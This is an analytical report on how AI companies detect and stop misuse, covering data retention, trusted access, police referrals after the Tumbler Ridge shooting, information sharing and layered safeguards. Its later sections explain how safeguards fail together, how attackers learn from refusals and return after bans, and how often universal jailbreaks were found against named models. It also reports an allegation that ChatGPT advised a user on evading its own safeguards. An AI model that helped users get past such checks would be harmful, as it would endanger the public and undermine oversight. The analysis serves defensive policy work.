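Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains how the company tried to close this gap for Fable and Mythos models. A 30-day storage rule took effect on June 9, 2026, on every platform that offers the models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

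The rule did not cover Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the models used in the biological cases, so organizations that already had zero data retention for those models could keep it. The chikungunya platform could therefore keep using Claude through services that stored nothing, though only with a weaker model.

Many legitimate customers disliked the rule. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold confidential information they may not be free to share, and some found it difficult to use a model whose provider kept their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyzes recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer, whose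 staff review them.

The system was due to reach customers in phases from the fall of 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, which temporarily reopened the gap it had closed in June. These customers probably would not plan an attack themselves. But Anthropic had also warned that thieves were stealing companies' credentials, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. OpenAI has its own approach, Private Safety Processing, which *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* compares with Anthropic's.

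Sending flags to the customer should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank that learns someone has stolen its key has good reason to cancel it. It would work badly for a weapons program run by an institution's own leaders, because the flags would go to the people responsible. Anthropic would need another way to learn about such a program, or a right to step in when the customer ignores repeated flags.

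### What bank customer checks achieve

Banks have tried something similar on a much larger scale, under money laundering laws that require them to verify customers' identities, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. But in 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in 2017 that authorities investigated only about a tenth of the suspicious transaction reports they received.

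Impostors also got past many of the checks. For the study *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted to set up companies without revealing who owned them. They sent more than 7,000 emails to incorporation firms in over 180 countries. International standards called for identity checks, but firms did not ask for proper identification in nearly half of their replies, and in 22 percent they asked for none at all.

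Seizure rates make banks look less effective than they are because they don't count the crimes that checks prevent, such as when a criminal gives up on opening an account. Banks also have a harder task than AI companies in some ways. They have to serve almost every adult and business, whereas an AI company can limit its biology program to a few thousand institutions and reject anyone it doubts. And a payment reveals little about its purpose, while a conversation with an AI model may describe the project in detail.

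Still, a system that lets most dirty money through can be worthwhile if it makes crime more expensive, but a biology program cannot accept a failure rate anywhere near that high. The shell company study is the more worrying comparison because the firms, like AI companies, earned money from each customer they accepted, and many skipped a check that would have lost them business. AI companies currently write most of their own standards for approving customers, and they publish no figures on how many impostors their reviewers catch.

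Researchers could test this in the same way. With a company's permission, they could submit applications from invented laboratories, some with forged documents and some with real ones, and count how many the reviewers approved. This would be a much better measure of a program than a list of the documents it requires.

### Stolen credentials and insiders

A thief who takes over a verified account also gains its approved access. Anthropic's cyber program reduces this risk by requiring organizations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. In the ShinyHunters case, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that time by at least two-thirds, but it would have made no difference in the intrusion that took only three hours.

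Anthropic will tighten the rules further on December 15, 2026, when Defense Access stops allowing long-lived keys and starts requiring phishing-resistant login. These measures make it much harder to steal access remotely, but they do not stop a verified person from selling it. People have sold scans of their own eyes for less than $30, and someone who needs money might also take a live selfie for a stranger.

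Insiders are even harder to screen out, because they are who they claim to be. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before prosecutors could bring charges, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had genuine credentials and worked at an institution that any trusted-access program would be designed to admit.

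An insider of that kind also needs an AI model less than most people do, because a trained scientist with access to a dangerous pathogen already has what an amateur lacks. Restricting AI would therefore reduce the threat from such an insider less than the threat from an amateur. The greater worry for an AI company is a qualified person who lacks one or two skills and can ask for help with them under cover of an approved project. OpenAI requires institutions to name someone to watch for insider threats, which addresses this risk if that person understands the science well enough to notice the misuse.

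### State institutions with real credentials

The institute behind the chikungunya project could probably prove its identity. It presumably has a real address, trained virologists and a plausible reason to study a disease that infects many people. An application that described only these things could be entirely truthful.

Location is currently the main barrier to such an institute getting access. Anthropic does not serve the countries in question, and it admitted its first biologists in partnership with the US government. Weber argues that the United States should deny these models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says continue to develop biological weapons. The government can also provide intelligence about particular institutes that no company could get from an application form.

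However, a rule based on country excludes far more people than it is meant to. Most of the projects in Anthropic's 30-day search were ordinary science, and their researchers would lose access along with the few who might be dangerous. An institute could also get around the rule by asking a colleague at an approved foreign university to submit its questions, or by setting up a company in a supported country, as MiniMax did to collect Claude's answers.

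Verified access should still be harder to get than an ordinary account. All five biology users got around the country block, but they did not have to show a passport or convince a reviewer that their employer existed. Building a convincing front would take a state program time and involve more people and documents that could expose it. A large weapons program could manage that, though, and it might decide that a weaker model or its own computers would be enough.

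### What honest researchers pay

Biologists who have done nothing wrong have to use weaker models or wait. In late August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but those in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

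The loss could be considerable. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design molecules that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. At that rate, a drug developer needs to make and test only about a fifth to a third as many candidates for each one that works. Scientists outside the access program have to send such questions to an Opus model instead.

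Large pharmaceutical companies should have little trouble qualifying, since they already have lawyers, security staff and compliance departments. A two-person startup or a university laboratory in a poor country may do equally legitimate research without them. OpenAI's biology programs are for organizations, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to get access.

Slow or narrow programs could weaken security too. The chikungunya platform's operator built the switch to a competitor's model because its academic customers disliked being blocked. Honest scientists who cannot get verified access may turn to services like that one, and their ordinary questions would help conceal the dangerous ones.

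## When a company tells the police or another company

A banned user loses one tool but can still carry out the plan without it. An AI company cannot search a house, take away a gun or arrest anyone, so stopping a violent user may depend on whether the company tells someone who can. In 2025, OpenAI considered whether to call the police about a teenager in western Canada and decided not to.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

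In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police.

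OpenAI banned the account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that about a dozen employees had debated the case and that some had urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police.

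Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognizing returning banned users missed. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared the account with the police. The timing suggests that OpenAI could have connected the account to her earlier if someone had known to look. The ban had also made her harder to watch, because her new account was one of hundreds of millions, whereas investigators had already reviewed her first.

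Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24 and said they were disappointed that it had brought no substantial new measures. In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI explained that it had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

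According to the letter, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have reported the case to the police, but it had not applied that rule to accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a similar review in March, wanting OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to involve Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in reviewing high-risk cases, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026).

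### What the lawsuits add

Altman apologized in April for not alerting the police. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI the same month. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that another 30 people who were at the school sued on September 2. British Columbia filed its own suit in California later that month.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police. The September 2 complaints also allege that public relations officials overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads those officials, had taken part in the original decision. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that when the province sued, none of its allegations had been tested in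 court.

| Claim | Basis | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reviewed and banned the account but did not call the police | OpenAI's letter | Admits it |
| Some employees urged a call | The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources | Says it considered a referral |
| Investigators formally recommended a call | Lawsuits | Disputes the lawsuits' account of its decision-making |
| Public relations officials overruled them | Lawsuits | Denies it |
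| ChatGPT advised her on evading its own safeguards | *Mother Jones* magazine | Says ChatGPT refused her more than 1,800 times |

The chat logs could settle the last claim. On December 3, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed and ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). Establishing who overruled whom will depend more on OpenAI's internal messages and on testimony from the people involved.

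OpenAI's count of refusals comes from a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company also says ChatGPT recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI answer the charge that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they make its failure to detect her harder to defend. Account-level monitoring ought to flag a user whom the model has refused 1,800 times, especially if many of those refusals came on the second account.

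British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". The local police already knew Van Rootselaar, having visited her home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. A report about her chats might have persuaded them to act again, or they might have added it to their records without acting.

### From detection to prevention

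The shooting is relevant here because the detector, the part of the system that usually gets the most attention, worked eight months beforehand. The attack was not on a catastrophic scale, and the shooter probably did not need an AI model to carry it out.

A detector prevents an attack only if four more steps succeed. A reviewer has to recognize the danger, the company has to report it, the police have to identify and reach the right person in time, and they need legal grounds to act. If the detector and each of these steps independently succeed 90 percent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 59 percent of the time. Improving the detector to 99 percent would raise that to 65 percent.

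The requirement that harm be "imminent" is especially poorly suited to the worst plots. A threat to shoot someone this month may meet the standard today, but a person who spends a year learning to make a pathogen might not meet it until the final weeks, and may have stopped asking a chatbot for help by then. A company that waits until harm is imminent loses much of the time it could have had to act on a slow project.

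OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still uses the word "imminent". It promises to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", though it repeats that the criteria are flexible. OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria to judge the risk. Like the other companies Cheon and colleagues studied, it does not publish those criteria.

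### Where to set the threshold

A company that reports too little will miss plots, but reporting too readily sends police to the homes of novelists, angry teenagers and people in a mental health crisis, and some of those visits will go badly. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause a family.

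In principle, reporting is worthwhile when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the user would really attack, s is the chance that a report lets the police stop the attack, H is the harm of the attack, and C is the harm of a needless report. Suppose the police would stop one real attack in five, and an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless visit. Reporting then pays off whenever p is above about 1 in 2,000. For a plot that could kill thousands, the threshold would be far lower still.

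These numbers are invented, but they show that "credible and imminent" may be much too strict a standard for mass violence. The calculation also leaves out that s depends on how many reports the police receive. Dangerous users are so rare that a low threshold would produce mostly false alarms, and each one would take officers away from other reports. Banks' reports of suspicious transactions have had a similar problem, and European authorities investigated only about a tenth of them. If AI companies sent the police hundreds of thousands of alarming chats a year, officers might never read the one from a user planning an attack.

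Fear of being reported could also make the evidence worse. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on a referral in Florida, warns that users who know they may be watched will censor themselves, including people who might have accepted help. OpenAI makes some allowance for this with its policy of not reporting users who threaten only to harm themselves.

In the Florida case, a referral led to an arrest. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He planned to wait in her gym's parking lot with flowers and shoot her if she refused to take him back. The automated system flagged the conversations, a human team reviewed them, and OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the records to the local sheriff about six days before the arrest. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해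 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

His lawyer said he owned no guns, so nobody knows whether he would have attacked her. The police had more evidence than the chats, because detectives could compare them with threatening texts he had sent her. The two articles date his threats to different months, March and May, so it is unclear how close the police came to the deadline he had set.

This case was also easy to judge because he supplied a target, a place, a method and a date. OpenAI now says a dangerous user may leave out these details, and anyone planning a catastrophe with any care would leave out all four.

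Outsiders cannot tell where companies set the threshold in practice, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic counts police referrals over violence in its transparency figures. O'Leary promised in February to work toward "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". OpenAI does publish how often governments ask it for data in an emergency. It received 28 such requests in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous half-year, when it disclosed data in response to one. But in those cases the authorities already had a concern, so the figures don't cover threats that only the company had seen.

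Both companies do count their reports of child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report such material when they learn of it, so they all have a similar event to count. A useful count of reports about violence would include how many the police followed up, and how many of those turned up a weapon, a real plan or nothing.

### Whether companies have a duty to warn

Therapists in California have had a duty to protect potential victims since the 1970s. In *Tarasoff*, a case about a student killed by a man who had told his therapist he intended to do it, the state's supreme court held that confidentiality ends when a patient is a danger to others. Bot Mutiny reports that in December, OpenAI described the duty as applying when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person" and argued that the company has no such duty.

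OpenAI has a point that it differs from a therapist, who knows the patient, is trained to judge threats, and sees few enough people to consider each one. However, OpenAI had assigned trained staff to read these particular conversations and decide whether to call the police. Its argument is stronger for conversations that nobody at the company read.

No Canadian law required OpenAI to report the account. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) argues for such a law, pointing out that banks and health professionals have reporting duties. Giansante thinks companies that set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong will tend not to act. That is plausible, but penalizing them for every missed threat would push them to report almost anything to protect themselves. A law could limit this by penalizing a company only for ignoring its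 own reviewers' findings or for having no competent review.

The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported in September that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". He favors requiring companies to report violent threats.

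American privacy law would probably not have stopped OpenAI from alerting the police. The Stored Communications Act, which restricts when online services may disclose users' messages, lets them give messages to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception does not require them to report. Its emergency wording resembles OpenAI's "imminent" standard and may partly explain it. The exception gives less protection to a company that reports a slower plot. It is also unclear whether the act applies to chatbots, and the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown that it does.

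Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely to take place. Anthropic treats certain features of Claude as covered by the act, but it is debatable whether a private chat with a model counts as hosting, since the act was written for services that store what users provide.

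### What companies tell each other

A company can also warn another company, which often has information the first one lacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. It concerned a network in Cambodia, probably in or near the border city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police officers.

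The two companies saw different parts of the operation. WhatsApp cannot normally read messages because they are encrypted, but it can see accounts behaving oddly and receive complaints from victims. OpenAI could read what the scammers asked ChatGPT to write and translate. It found forged passports, fake trading screens and records of workers' debts and fines, which suggested that some of the scammers were victims of trafficking.

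OpenAI banned the accounts and shared further indicators with other companies and the authorities. The scammers' messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of people and that some had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses. WhatsApp's lead came too late for those victims, but it may have protected others. Such warnings help most against operations that use many accounts on many services. They don't help against a person who plots alone and talks only to a chatbot, because WhatsApp would have nothing to notice.

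Companies share identifiers, such as email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, so that other companies can search their own records for the same people. They also share descriptions of methods, including jailbreaks, so that the recipient can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it on its systems. Investigators exchange much of this information directly. For example, Microsoft gave OpenAI details of hackers' infrastructure, and Anthropic warned Apple and Google about a studio's dating apps.

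Companies share some of this information through industry bodies such as GIFCT. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. This covers the jailbreaks that matter most for catastrophic misuse, and a member that learns of one can test its own models the same day. But the developer of a permissive open-weight model may not be a member, and malicious users can switch to that model.

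Antitrust law bars competitors from using a safety forum to discuss prices, and an agreement to refuse the same customers could look like a boycott. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an explicit exemption for it. Because both concern computer security, they cover details of a hacker's servers but not a list of biologists who asked suspicious questions. Companies therefore have less legal certainty about sharing information on biological threats, where a missed warning could kill the most people.

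Privacy law also treats account details differently from conversations. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, a service may share a user's account details with another company more freely than the contents of their messages, which it may disclose only under narrow exceptions. European law requires a legal basis for sharing either. The receiving company may therefore learn that an email address belongs to someone suspicious but not why, and have to repeat the investigation using its own records.

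Companies have good reason to be slow to share people's names. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months. If it had immediately reported each of those bans to every other AI company, a mistaken ban could have shut an innocent person out of all of them, and the others might not have learned of a successful appeal to Anthropic. Sharing details of a hacking group's servers carries much less of this risk. When a company suspects someone of planning violence, it is usually better to tell the police than a competitor, because the police can check the suspicion and are answerable to a court.

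### Whether a stopped attempt counts as an incident

Laws on AI incidents mostly cover harm that has already happened, so they don't fully fill the gap left by voluntary reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The kind of incident relevant to misuse is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

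Tumbler Ridge would not have qualified. A plot to release a pathogen would not qualify either if a company detected and stopped it, because nobody would have been harmed. The 24-hour rule only shortens the deadline for reporting incidents that already meet the definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours.

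The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The threshold is much lower than California's, since a single death can be enough if the AI system led to it directly or indirectly. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers ten days to make a first report of a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU requirement also applies only after something has gone wrong, so a developer that bans a would-be attacker in time has no serious incident to report.

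Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. For AI misuse, the equivalent would be a confidential report on each serious attempt a company stopped, with the dates of the first suspicious request, the first flag and the ban. Governments could then compare companies and notice when the same group had approached several of them. Under current rules, Anthropic would not have had to report any of its five biological cases as an incident in California or the EU, and it told governments about the chikungunya platform voluntarily.

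## Whether the layers together can stop a determined attacker

AI companies combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for this approach because no single technique makes AI safe enough. Whether the combination can prevent a catastrophe depends on how many people try to cause one, how long each attempt takes, and what happens after a safeguard works.

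### Two ways to do the arithmetic

Suppose a company's safeguards have a 99 percent chance of stopping any one campaign. If ten groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. If 100 groups try, it is about 63 percent. To bring the chance down to 1 percent with 100 groups, the safeguards would have to stop 99.99 percent of campaigns.

A longer project gives the defender more chances to detect an attacker, so even a mediocre detector can work well. Suppose a group needs a model's help for 40 weeks and the company has a 5 percent chance of detecting it each week. The chance of detecting the group at some point is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent. A weekly chance of 11 percent would raise the total to about 99 percent.

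But the number of groups still matters. If ten groups each run such a project, the chance that at least one finishes undetected is about 75 percent.

All these figures depend on three assumptions that do not reliably hold: that safeguards fail independently, that attackers learn nothing from being blocked, and that detection ends their project.

### Safeguards that fail together

Two safeguards that each miss 10 percent of campaigns will both miss just 1 percent if their failures are unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for safeguards whose failures are correlated:

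chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent of campaigns get past both safeguards, compared with 1 percent if there were no correlation. The chance that at least one of ten campaigns succeeds rises from 10 to 43 percent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested seven safeguards on two small, older open-weight models. Multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates overstated the combination's safety in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. One classifier provided most of the protection. It cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74 to 3 percent, while five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect. A second kind of attack got past that classifier 19 percent of the time. These rates don't apply to commercial systems, which are stronger,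 but the number of layers is a poor guide to how strong those systems are too.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety engineering at particle physics experiments, explains why a rare event that defeats every layer can matter more than all the ordinary failures. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 times will fail together by coincidence once in 10,000. If a common cause also defeats both once in 1,000 times, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and a third barrier with the same weakness would barely help.

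Stolen API keys and zero data retention can each weaken several safeguards at once. If one project in five escaped all detection through a route like these, the company would find 70 percent of all 40-week projects instead of 87 percent.

Campaigns can also succeed or fail together. If 100 groups all rely on the same jailbreak, which has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that any of them succeeds is 1 percent, compared with 63 percent if their attempts were independent. But if the jailbreak works, all 100 groups get through.

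### Attackers who learn and come back

An attacker whose request is blocked can learn which wording to avoid. Suppose the weekly chance of detection starts at 5 percent but falls by a tenth each week as the group learns. The company then finds only 39 percent of projects that last 40 weeks. Even if the projects never ended, it would find no more than about 40 percent.

Groups can learn from one another too. If the first campaign has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure adds one percentage point to the next group's chance, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one of ten campaigns succeeds. The company can also retrain its classifiers after each attempt, so the actual odds depend on whether the attackers or the company learns faster.

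Detection may not end a project. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of a ban, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account. If only one detection in five ends a project and the group otherwise resumes immediately, the company's weekly chance of stopping a project falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. Over 40 weeks, it would stop 33 percent of projects. Groups running shorter campaigns can start over, so ten groups that each try five times make 50 attempts.

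| Assumption | At least one of ten groups succeeds | A 40-week project is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three problems | 10% | 87% |
| Safeguards fail together | 43% | 70% |
| Attackers learn | 43% | 39% |
| Detection often fails to end the project | 39% | 33% |

With all three problems at once, the company would stop only about 8 percent of the 40-week projects. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that acting on detections more effectively would help more than detecting projects more often. When only one detection in five ends a project, doubling the weekly chance of detection raises the share of projects stopped from 33 to 55 percent, while ending the project after every detection raises it to 87 percent.

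### A fuller model for amateurs

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, combine refusals, classifiers, identity checks, bans and repairs in one model. They measure every safeguard by how much time it adds to an attacker's project.

Experts first estimate how many people would attempt an attack each year, how long each would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time. Red-teamers then measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and a separate test measures the time needed to replace banned accounts. The company adds these delays to the project and recalculates the risk:

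annual risk = number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long different people are willing to continue. Suppose 100 people start a project, 20 would keep going for six months, and only two would keep going for two years. Safeguards that lengthen a six-month project to two years reduce the number who could finish from 20 to two, even if the company never identifies anyone.

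The hypothetical company keeps testing its safeguards after release. It pays for reported jailbreaks, buys them on the black market if they become cheap enough for an amateur, and updates its defenses every day. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to become unacceptable because attackers need time to use the model's advice. A company that restricts access within a month would act in time.

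This is a good argument that imperfect safeguards can protect against amateurs. It covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and assumes that each attempt takes at least two weeks. Clymer and colleagues say such an argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm or when the harm could follow within days. They also call their model's inputs highly uncertain.

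### The case that these defenses can scale

In Redwood Research's 2024 proposal for managing catastrophic misuse, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris rely on an amateur needing at least hundreds of answers, while the company needs to catch only one request.

Their plan also addresses the three problems in the table. Some monitors would see only the request, others only the answer, and others a paraphrased or incomplete copy, so they would be less likely to fail together. Permanent bans for attempted jailbreaks would leave attackers little chance to learn, and passport checks and reports to the FBI would make it harder for them to resume the project.

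Before launch, several red teams of biologists and AI specialists would each try to get about 50 dangerous requests past the safeguards. The plan would pass only if the teams were very likely to get caught. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that an attacker might need only one to 30 excellent answers, though they doubt that so few would help much with a biological weapon.

Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, spent a decade working on attacks of this kind and long doubted that anyone could prevent them, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a 2026 podcast interview. He now thinks defenders can have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over a long conversation, because the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep working toward it for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. He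 still expects a determined expert to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's defenses within weeks.

An attacker also has to succeed at many things outside the chat. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances of completing each stage. Five stages with a 50 percent chance each give an overall chance of about 3 percent. If a model makes one stage certain, the overall chance only doubles to 6 percent. But if it raises the chance at every stage to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to 33 percent.

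Multiplying the chances of success at each stage can make an attack look harder than it is, because an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. If two independent routes each have a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent.

Some of the outside obstacles are also weaker than they should be. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. No US federal rule required them to screen such orders.

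Defenders can use AI too, which helps most in computer security. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that software tools have for years been better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems.

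The hope that defenders can keep up is weaker in biology than in computer security. Amodei argues that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Even in computer security, defenders may act too slowly. Gleave says some hospitals take more than a year to install software patches.

### The case that they cannot

A state has the money, scientists and computers to overcome most of the obstacles that would stop an amateur. Neither Redwood's plan nor the model for amateurs gives good reason to expect that a company could stop a patient state program.

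States may be less likely than small groups to want a pandemic. Amodei argues that even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks, and he worries more about small groups causing mass destruction because there are more of them. A state could still run a secret weapons program, and the argument is less reassuring about attacks on power grids or other vital systems, because a state can aim those at an enemy.

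Small groups can also look for the company with the weakest safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four companies' models for FAR.AI in July (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that experts selected. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

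| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a race that begins when one model refuses an attacker. The attacker then gives up, attracts enough attention to get caught, or finds a model that complies. Companies can improve their odds of stopping the attacker by sharing warnings, but only if they recognize the same person across their services.

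The results are less alarming for biology. Expert-guided attacks produced no universal biological jailbreak in Grok 4.5, although they had produced ten in the earlier Grok 4.3. Gleave describes both weaker models as notably robust in biology, which companies addressed first. Someone planning a biological attack would therefore have fewer easy alternatives among these four models than someone planning a chemical one.

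The costs in the table cover finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, not completing a weapons project. The tests left out attacks that adapt to each refusal, so a capable attacker might break the stronger models for less than random search would cost. The comparison excluded open-weight models, but Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

Even good safeguards may not be enough if society cannot tolerate a single failure. Amodei writes that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". If there is one serious attempt a year and the safeguards have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of at least one success in ten years is about 10 percent.

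How often anyone will attempt this is very uncertain. Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use a model this way may not want to. Violent individuals may lack the patience for months of work or prefer attacks that let them choose their victims. Amodei thinks this protection is too weak to rely on, because ideologically motivated terrorists have shown more patience and motives can change.

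### Defenses outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) argues that society should put most of its defenses against misuse outside the model, because a model often lacks the information it would need to recognize it. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary message with a link to a malicious website. A model asked to write the message has no information about the website, but an email filter can check the link.

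Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against relying on refusals. They think finding malicious accounts afterward is much easier than making a model safe, because investigators can examine hundreds of requests and sometimes the resulting attack. They also think bans and prosecution might deter people. They propose requiring every company that hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor misuse and report on it.

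Outside defenses are also less likely to fail together with an AI company's safeguards. Someone who jailbreaks a model still has to get past a supplier that screens orders for genetic material. If the supplier catches 90 percent of dangerous orders and the attacker has no other source, screening cuts the remaining risk to a tenth, even when the attacker used a stolen account or an open-weight model.

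Kapoor and Narayanan call restrictions on access brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. They expect them to help for only a few months, until similar abilities become widely available, and would rather invest in screening, access controls for dangerous materials and computer security. But they admit that governments have underinvested in this work, partly because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies.

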